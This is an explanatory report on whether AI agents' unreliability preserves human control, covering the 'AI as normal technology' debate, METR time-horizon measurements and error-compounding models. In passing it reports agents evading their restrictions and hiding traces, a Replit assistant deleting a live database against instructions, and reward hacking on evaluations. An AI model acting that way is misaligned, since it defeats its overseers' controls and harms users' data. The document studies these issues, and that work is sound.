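# Evidence that current AI agents remain unreliable and dependent on supervision

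## The view that AI below human level only displaces labour

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a set of files. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can turn an instruction into a working program or a finished spreadsheet within hours. Companies already let agents modify code, manage databases and run office procedures, and people disagree about where this will lead.

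According to the labour-displacement view, AI with less general ability than humans will change who does the work but will not endanger human control, meaning people's continuing ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems. Proponents of its strongest form accept that agents will take over a great many tasks, perhaps whole occupations, and deny only that a loss of control follows. They argue that an agent that sometimes goes wrong needs someone to set its goal, check its work and rescue it, and that an employer who removes that person has to deal with the errors. Taking power from people who want to keep it would be a longer and harder project than any job an employer assigns, and no one would step in to help when a move failed. On this view, the unreliability that makes supervisors necessary also keeps them in control.

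### Who holds it, and how much of it

The writers closest to this view each hold only part of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, comes closest to a full statement. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and call it a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because firms have to build products out of models and then reorganise work around them, and because errors have serious consequences where AI would matter most. They predict that people's work will increasingly consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, much as factory workers came to monitor machines. In a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*,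 Narayanan writes that AI automates tasks, not jobs, which is a milder claim than a forecast of mass displacement.

In a separate argument about safety, they accept that AI will keep getting more capable and propose to stop capable systems from acquiring power. They would mostly use old methods from engineering and computer security: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, and "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", they write, so they expect market forces to favour keeping people in control. They also argue that a system that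 took its orders too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their thesis and make no claim about what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe. The systems in that world are far more advanced than those of 2025, so their thesis is not about AI below human level. In September 2025, in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that slow impact does not depend on capabilities stalling, and that a disappointing new model is no reason to agree with them. They also said that the economic and safety arguments barely overlap and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Evidence that agents fail at long tasks therefore supports the labour-displacement view much more than it supports theirs.

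Kapoor and Narayanan qualified the position further during 2026. In May they conceded in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker, unlike a firm, can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In an interview with Mounk the same month, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he called threats to humanity's existence a valid concern, but still expected decades between capability and impact.

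The largest revision came in September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got around their restrictions in several incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in the newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that controlling agents is not a solved problem. They said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They still held that the "rogue" behaviour came to light while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their traces. This is about as close as they come to saying that poor performance protects people, and it is a claim about what happens early on. Their position on labour has changed less. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026), Unger and Narayanan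 call some of the attempts to automate all human work deeply unpromising, and want research into AI that works with people.

Others accept only half of this view. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he accepts that effects on the labour market are slow, pointing to average growth and unemployment below 5%, but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because even the developers don't foresee them. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, holds nearly the reverse view. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he dismisses existential risk as "a made-up risk", yet he has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already be here, so his confidence can hardly rest on agents being bad at their work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal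 Technology* rejects most of the framework, including the claim that control (placing limits around an AI) is enough without alignment (making the AI itself behave as intended).

### One task from instruction to result

To judge how much an agent's failures matter, suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks it to match last month's invoices against the bank statement, list the unpaid ones, and draft a reminder to each customer who owes money.

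The model by itself can only produce text. A scaffold is the software that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. (Claude Code, for example, is a scaffold that lets Anthropic's Claude models work as programmers.) The scaffold sends the model the bookkeeper's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to open the invoice folder, and the scaffold opens it and returns the contents. The model then requests the bank statement, and the exchange continues for perhaps sixty rounds, until the model produces a list and eleven draft emails and reports that the task is done.

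Around the thirtieth round, the agent wrongly marks two invoices as unpaid because the customer paid both with a single transfer and it finds no payment equal to either amount. The bookkeeper happens to be watching and types a correction. This is an intervention, which means a human action during the run that corrects, redirects, unblocks or stops the agent. Entering a password that the agent lacks or killing the run would also count. Reading the finished list afterwards would not, though it also takes up her time.

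A success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated standard. If an agent does the books for a hundred different months and eighty have no wrong entries, its success rate is 80%. If the standard is relaxed to "no customer receives a reminder by mistake", the figure goes up although the agent has not changed. The figure also depends on whether runs with an intervention count as successes, and published claims are often vague about this. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, with no further human guidance or corrections in the final run. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google never defined its standard for human help. Google also left unclear whether anyone had restarted agents by hand, approved a step or fixed something, and how many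 attempts preceded the successful run.

### Succeeding once and succeeding dependably

Capability is whether an agent can ever do a task, while reliability is how dependably it does the task across repeated attempts, changed conditions and time. An agent that once got a month's invoices right has shown capability, but a bookkeeper who wants to leave it unsupervised next month needs to know how reliable it is.

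Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: consistency (the same result when the task is repeated), robustness (tolerance of a reworded request or a tool that times out), predictability (confidence that matches actual performance) and safety (a limit on how bad the failures are). An average success rate shows none of these. Suppose two agents each do the books for ten months, repeat each month ten times, and succeed in 80 of the 100 runs. The first gets the same eight months right every time and always fails on the two with foreign-currency payments, while the second gets each month right eight times out of ten. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over the tasks, so the first agent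 scores 1 and the second 0.36. A bookkeeper using the first agent can do the foreign-currency months herself and leave the rest to it, but she would have to check all of the second agent's work.

A success rate also does not show whether a failure was minor, such as a misformatted date, or severe. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

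Unreliable agents can still be capable, however. As of December 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a Berkeley organisation that tests AI models, reported in November that public models have an even chance of completing some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In May Kapoor and Narayanan, despite their complaints about Google's operating system, counted it as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task, with little or no human help, without getting stuck or confused. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) expresses doubt that a new autonomy record will by itself persuade American companies to give agents control.

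### What ties unreliability to human control

An agent that often makes mistakes is a nuisance to its owner, but its unreliability keeps people in control only if four other conditions hold.

The view assumes that a person has to start the work and steer it, and there is decent support for this. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that benchmarks mostly use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and the goal may shift along the way. The bookkeeper's instruction, for example, left out the customer who is disputing a bill, and somebody has to know about that customer. But people choose to provide some of this steering. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call handing over larger tasks end to end an "ever-present temptation", and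 they rely on the added safety risk to hold employers back, though an employer who can tolerate more errors has less reason to hold back.

The view also assumes that long projects will fail before they produce anything nobody asked for. On this argument, escaping human control would take many steps in a row, against resistance, and an agent that fails at a combined bank transfer would fail at one of those steps too. Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim about agents trained by trial and error to maximise a single objective over a long period, a design notorious for producing unintended behaviour. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real situations. Even if the broader assumption holds, it rules out only harm that requires a long project. An agent could still do harm in a few steps, for example by deleting a database.

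The view also depends on people noticing the failures. OpenAI has told users of its agent that they are "always in control" and can interrupt it or stop a task at any point. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes that promise and objects that overseeing an agent is neither easy nor natural. The bookkeeper caught the error because she happened to look; in the finished list, the two invoices wrongly marked unpaid look the same as unpaid ones. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that the misbehaviour in the 2026 incidents came out before it did serious harm, while a column in The Indian Express, *AI's real danger is not the future*, stresses that people took weeks to notice. The same column describes a coding agent whose faulty command deleted files for four minutes before the agent identified the cause, and an archive in Bengaluru lost about 15% of its records.

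Finally, checking the agent's work has to take less time than delegating saves. Suppose the bookkeeper's monthly matching takes three hours by hand, and the agent gets it right 80% of the time. If she checks every result and redoes the failures herself, the failures take her 36 minutes a month on average, so delegating saves time only if checking takes less than two hours and 24 minutes. If the only way to check is to match everything again, she saves nothing and will stop either using the agent or checking its work. METR (2026) notes that some tasks, where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, need success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating. It adds that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes more human labour.

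Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same pressure in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. If a person must approve every action, they write, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They propose less burdensome oversight through periodic audits, monitoring that calls on a person only when a system departs from expected behaviour, and designs that make an agent's actions reversible.

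## How long a task agents can finish

Most claims about how long agents can work without help rest on a measure called the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the labour-displacement view is right that agents cannot finish long work, their time horizons should be short and stay short.

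People often misread the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a person, not the agent. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and answers to common questions, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

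### How METR turns human hours into a horizon

METR first times how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a developer between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between one minute and thirty hours, and seven machine-learning research problems each count as eight hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples alone.

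The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

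The agents then tried each task about eight times, and software marked every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark was roughly the score the human professionals had achieved. METR now runs each task six times, then checks for reward hacks, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work. Programs flag suspicious runs, and several people review them.

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the decline:

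P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure chooses h and b separately for each agent, so that the curve makes the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty, and the slope b determines how large that factor is. When t equals h the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which only changes the scale of b.)

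To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 1/0.8 − 1, which is 0.25, and so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Dividing 1.386 by 0.6 gives 2.31, and 2 to the power of 2.31 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The agent would succeed at 23% of four-hour tasks. An employer who needs 98% reliability, the level METR mentions for some critical work that is hard to check, could hand over only tasks that take about 40 seconds or less.

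That last number shows how fast the curve falls, but it is unreliable. METR does not publish horizons at such high success rates because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could skew the result. It expects the trend at higher rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. METR found both patterns in GPT-5. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its failures are therefore predictable, like those of the bookkeeping agent that always mishandled foreign-currency payments.

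### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at two seconds. By March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

They also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. In 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the agent had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but it gave up too early in 16, against GPT-4's 8. (The comparison is a little unfair to o1, whose failures came on harder tasks.)

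METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and gave new estimates for 14 models. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 60 minutes, with a 95% interval of 32 to 106 minutes. The estimates were 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025 (about 2 to 8 hours), and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025 (just under 3 to just over 12 hours).

Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with an estimate of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra had joined METR and thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it was running out of tasks.

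METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. If horizons on the new and old tasks are comparable, Cotra's original forecast was about right.

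Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, much shorter than the 207 days in the original paper. METR's January update had already found faster growth in recent years, with doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months from March 2025. This figure can differ from 3.6 months because the two endpoints come from different sets of tasks.

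Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) relayed METR's 80% figures for o3 and GPT-5 on the first set of tasks. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes on the second set.

| Model | Task set | 50% horizon | 95% interval for the 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | First, 170 tasks | 1 h 34 min | 48 min to 2 h 45 min | 20 min |
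| GPT-5 (August 2025) | First, 170 tasks | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Second, 228 tasks | 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | About 1 h 10 min |

For models up to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the gap is about tenfold. If the gap for the best public models of late 2026 is between fivefold and tenfold, a headline 50% horizon of 27 hours, or about three days' work, would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly three to five hours, or about half a day's work. An agent with these horizons would still have been far ahead of every model available in March 2025 at either success rate.

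### How precise the figures are

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that its true horizon could be less than one working day or more than eight. The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the second set, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. The strongest agents pass most of them, so METR has few failures to use in estimating the task length at which success drops to half. METR had also timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated how long the others take. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

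Better data would be expensive. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

The human times are rough as well. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks probably rank among the longest partly because somebody overestimated their length, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure of the size. Leaving out the tasks whose descriptions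 and solutions are public lowers the original figure by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

The shape of the fitted curve also distorts the estimates. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, so it falls to 80% success at shorter task lengths and to 50% at longer ones. METR tested this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

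Much of the tenfold gap between the two horizons therefore comes from the shape of the fitted curve. On the altered record the gap is about four- or fivefold, close to what it was for earlier models. METR also tried other ways of fitting the data, and for recent models the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. But the agents did fail some easy tasks, and someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a ten-minute job has more reason to care about those failures than about the 50% horizon.

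These corrections mostly stay within METR's published intervals, and they affect the trend less than they affect any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis in November, treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's average ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

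If every estimate of how long humans take on a task were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the time it takes horizons to double would not change. Errors that affect only part of the scale can change it. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though METR's public data cannot settle whether it did. Stronger people would finish faster, making the hardest tasks look shorter than they are and progress at the top of the scale look slower than it is.

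The doubling time is steady only in a limited sense, because it also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from its first set of tasks to its second, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR believes the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

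A re-estimate from October also suggests that equal multiples of task length do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks and dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose close to linearly elsewhere. An agent therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

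This makes some past progress look greater than it was. METR's second set puts the first GPT-4, from early 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour, so models crossed the entire easy part of the scale in those two years. It explains much less of the growth since then. The best horizons have been above 30 minutes since before March 2025, in a part of the scale where Fithian finds METR's assumption roughly holds.

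### What the hours leave out

Critics have also asked whether a horizon measures anything that matters outside METR's tests. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care put into the tasks. One resembles a very hard version of the bookkeeper's job, in which the agent must match payments from different currencies and time zones by following a 3,000-word specification. People took nearly 24 hours on average to do it. Marcus objects to METR rating a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes, and then rating an AI by the problems it gets right half the time.

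A 50% success rate is a poor threshold for deciding which tasks an employer can hand over to an agent, since few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got every second month wrong. The threshold matters less for tracking progress. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis at 80%, the tasks agents could finish were shorter, but their length doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days at 50%.

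Marcus also objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty, and this objection is harder to answer. METR itself calls human time a very imperfect proxy for what is difficult for a model. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, AI success does not fall as projects take humans longer, so METR's kind of time horizon may not exist for that work.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or endanger anyone. Witkin considers the tasks unrealistic. Software can score all of them, which rules out most work that calls for value judgements. None involves other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and very few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. Witkin also argues that the human times come from a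 very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers.

METR has tested some of this. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messiest of METR's tasks are tidier than most office work, so these results are only limited evidence about such work.

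A task's length in hours also depends on who is timed. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take someone who knows the project between 1.5 and about 5.5 hours. A firm that compares an agent with an experienced employee should therefore expect much less than the headline horizon suggests.

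METR mostly agrees that a horizon can show only so much. On its results page, it answers "no" to the question of whether an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. The horizon reflects what someone with little background knowledge, such as a new hire, could do. It also comes mainly from software work, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the paper's authors has nevertheless defended its central findings against criticism of its methods.

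But "almost nothing" is too harsh. The largest error ErnestScribbler tried in the human completion times changes a horizon by a factor of 2.3, while the reported horizon has grown about 27-fold since March 2025. Even allowing generously for the change in tasks, agents can now finish self-contained software work that was far beyond them in early 2025. It is doubtful whether this progress carries over to ordinary work, and companies' own records offer a check.

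Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same day as METR's November report, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizon, or length of task agents can finish, was 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks made up of tasks that a program can grade, which leave out the messiness of real work.

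A gap of that size would be a serious problem for anyone who reads METR's hours as hours of ordinary research work. But Naam is testing extrapolations of the chart, which can be wrong even if the underlying measurements are sound. The comparison also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released figures in similar detail. The gap is much stronger evidence that METR's hours do not apply to everyday work than that METR has mismeasured its own tasks.

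### Tasks that need judgment

Most of METR's tasks are verifiable, meaning that someone can check the result quickly and objectively, for instance by running tests. For its November report, METR added open-ended tasks, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them.

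METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful. In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The first result is striking but hard to interpret. METR's staff design evaluations for a living and know which ones they lack, so a capable newcomer might not have satisfied them either. The philosophy task is the better comparison because people did it too. It also tests the ability to tell good reasoning from bad without an answer key, which supervisors need all the time.

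The weakness most likely comes from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, and it has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to take, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with this explanation. It found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

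Sayash Kapoor, who expects people to keep specifying and overseeing AI's work, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. They support his expectation better than the time horizons do. An agent that can finish three days of programming still needs somebody to decide what is worth programming, and the longer it can work alone, the more work a bad early decision will waste. The advantage may not last, however, because Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving at the hard-to-score tasks.

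## How errors add up over a long task

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because a long task has more places to make one. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and it can never repair an error. Its chance of finishing is then

P = pⁿ

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. At the same rate, the bookkeeper's agent, which needed about sixty rounds to match the invoices, would finish without an error 55% of the time. This compounding of errors is the main reason to expect long projects to fail before they produce any result that people didn't ask for. A project to escape human control would presumably take far more than 500 steps.

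The same formula looks much less discouraging when it is solved for the number of steps. The chance of success falls to s after

n = ln s / ln p

steps. With s at one half, that is 69 steps for an agent that is right 99% of the time, 693 steps at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to explain how the length of task that models can finish could grow exponentially while their scores on short tests barely move. A test made of single questions would register the step from 99% to 99.9% as less than one point of progress, although it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

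### A half-life for agents

Real work does not come in countable steps of equal size. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by counting minutes of human working time instead. The central quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of a task, given that none has happened yet. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that each agent's hazard rate is roughly constant. Its success rate then decays with task length in the way a radioactive sample decays with time, and its 50% horizon, T50, is its half-life:

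success = 2^(−t/T50)

Here, the chance of success depends on a task's total length, so it is the same whether a one-hour task is six ten-minute pieces or sixty one-minute pieces. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

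Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives a horizon of 0.32 times T50, and setting it to 0.99 gives 1/69 of T50. For the 27-hour T50 that METR reported in November 2026, the 80% horizon would be about 8.7 hours and the 99% horizon about 23 minutes.

The 80% prediction can be compared with published figures. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for Opus 4.5, from before the task set changed. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a 50% horizon of sixteen hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and Naam puts its 80% horizon on METR's chart at four hours.

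| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, METR | METR's 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | About 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h | 5 h 9 min | 4 h | 0.25 |

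Every measured share is below 0.32, so these agents do worse on shorter tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. It is hard to tell how much worse, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten METR's fitted curve and lower the 80% horizon, as with Opus 4.6, and the Mythos figure is at the length where METR runs out of tasks. METR also found that curves with one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each. The slope determines the ratio between the two horizons, so much of the spread from 0.09 to 0.25 is probably noise.

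### Whether the hazard rate changes during a task

Agents can often recover from an error, but both formulas assume that the first one ends the task. A programming agent that writes a faulty line can run the tests, read the error message and fix the line. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of those errors. Then only one step in a thousand ends the task, so the agent finishes 100 steps 90% of the time and 500 steps 61% of the time, compared with 37% and under 1% if it fixed none. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

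People may be better still at recovering. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at going back to fix a failed subtask. (He also pointed out a duller explanation: the graph pools people of different ability, and the stronger ones account for more of the successes on long tasks.)

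Hamilton (2026) then tested the constant rate directly by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

success = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out, and when κ is below 1, it falls. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, compared with about 0.37 for people. The estimates showed no clear improvement as models got stronger. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but the rate didn't fall any faster as they worked.

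This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

An agent whose hazard rate falls during a task succeeds more often on very long tasks, and less often on short ones, than an agent with the same horizon and a constant hazard rate. The table below applies three curves to an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The third is METR's logistic curve, with its slope set to give the same 80% horizon as the second.

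| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 54-hour task | Success on a 1,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 8.7 h | 23 min | 25% | 1 in 140 billion |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 h | 84 seconds | 35% | 0.2% |
| Logistic | 4.1 h | 3 min | 38% | 7% |

The last two curves agree at both of the success rates METR publishes, yet they differ almost thirtyfold on a task of 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. They can also differ more at 99% than they do here. Ord reports that when each is fitted separately to METR's data, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Hamilton compared the two on 14 language models and each fitted better on seven, so the data do not clearly favour either. He estimates that telling them apart on easy work, where an agent might fail once in 10,000 attempts, would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has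 228. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", and Marcus also criticises the lack of data at 95% and 99%.

The hazard rate may also appear to fall in these curves because some tasks are harder per minute than others, a problem Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour, the other half have a half-life of nine hours, and the hazard rate is constant within each task. Across all the tasks, an agent would have a 29% chance of failing in the first hour, but an agent that reached the eleventh hour would have only a 7.5% chance of failing during it. The rate drops because nearly all the runs that survive that long are on the easier kind of task, not because the agent has become more careful.

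Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. Whenever METR's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5 and both Opus models, the curve is compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, and better measurements of the same kind would not show which is correct.

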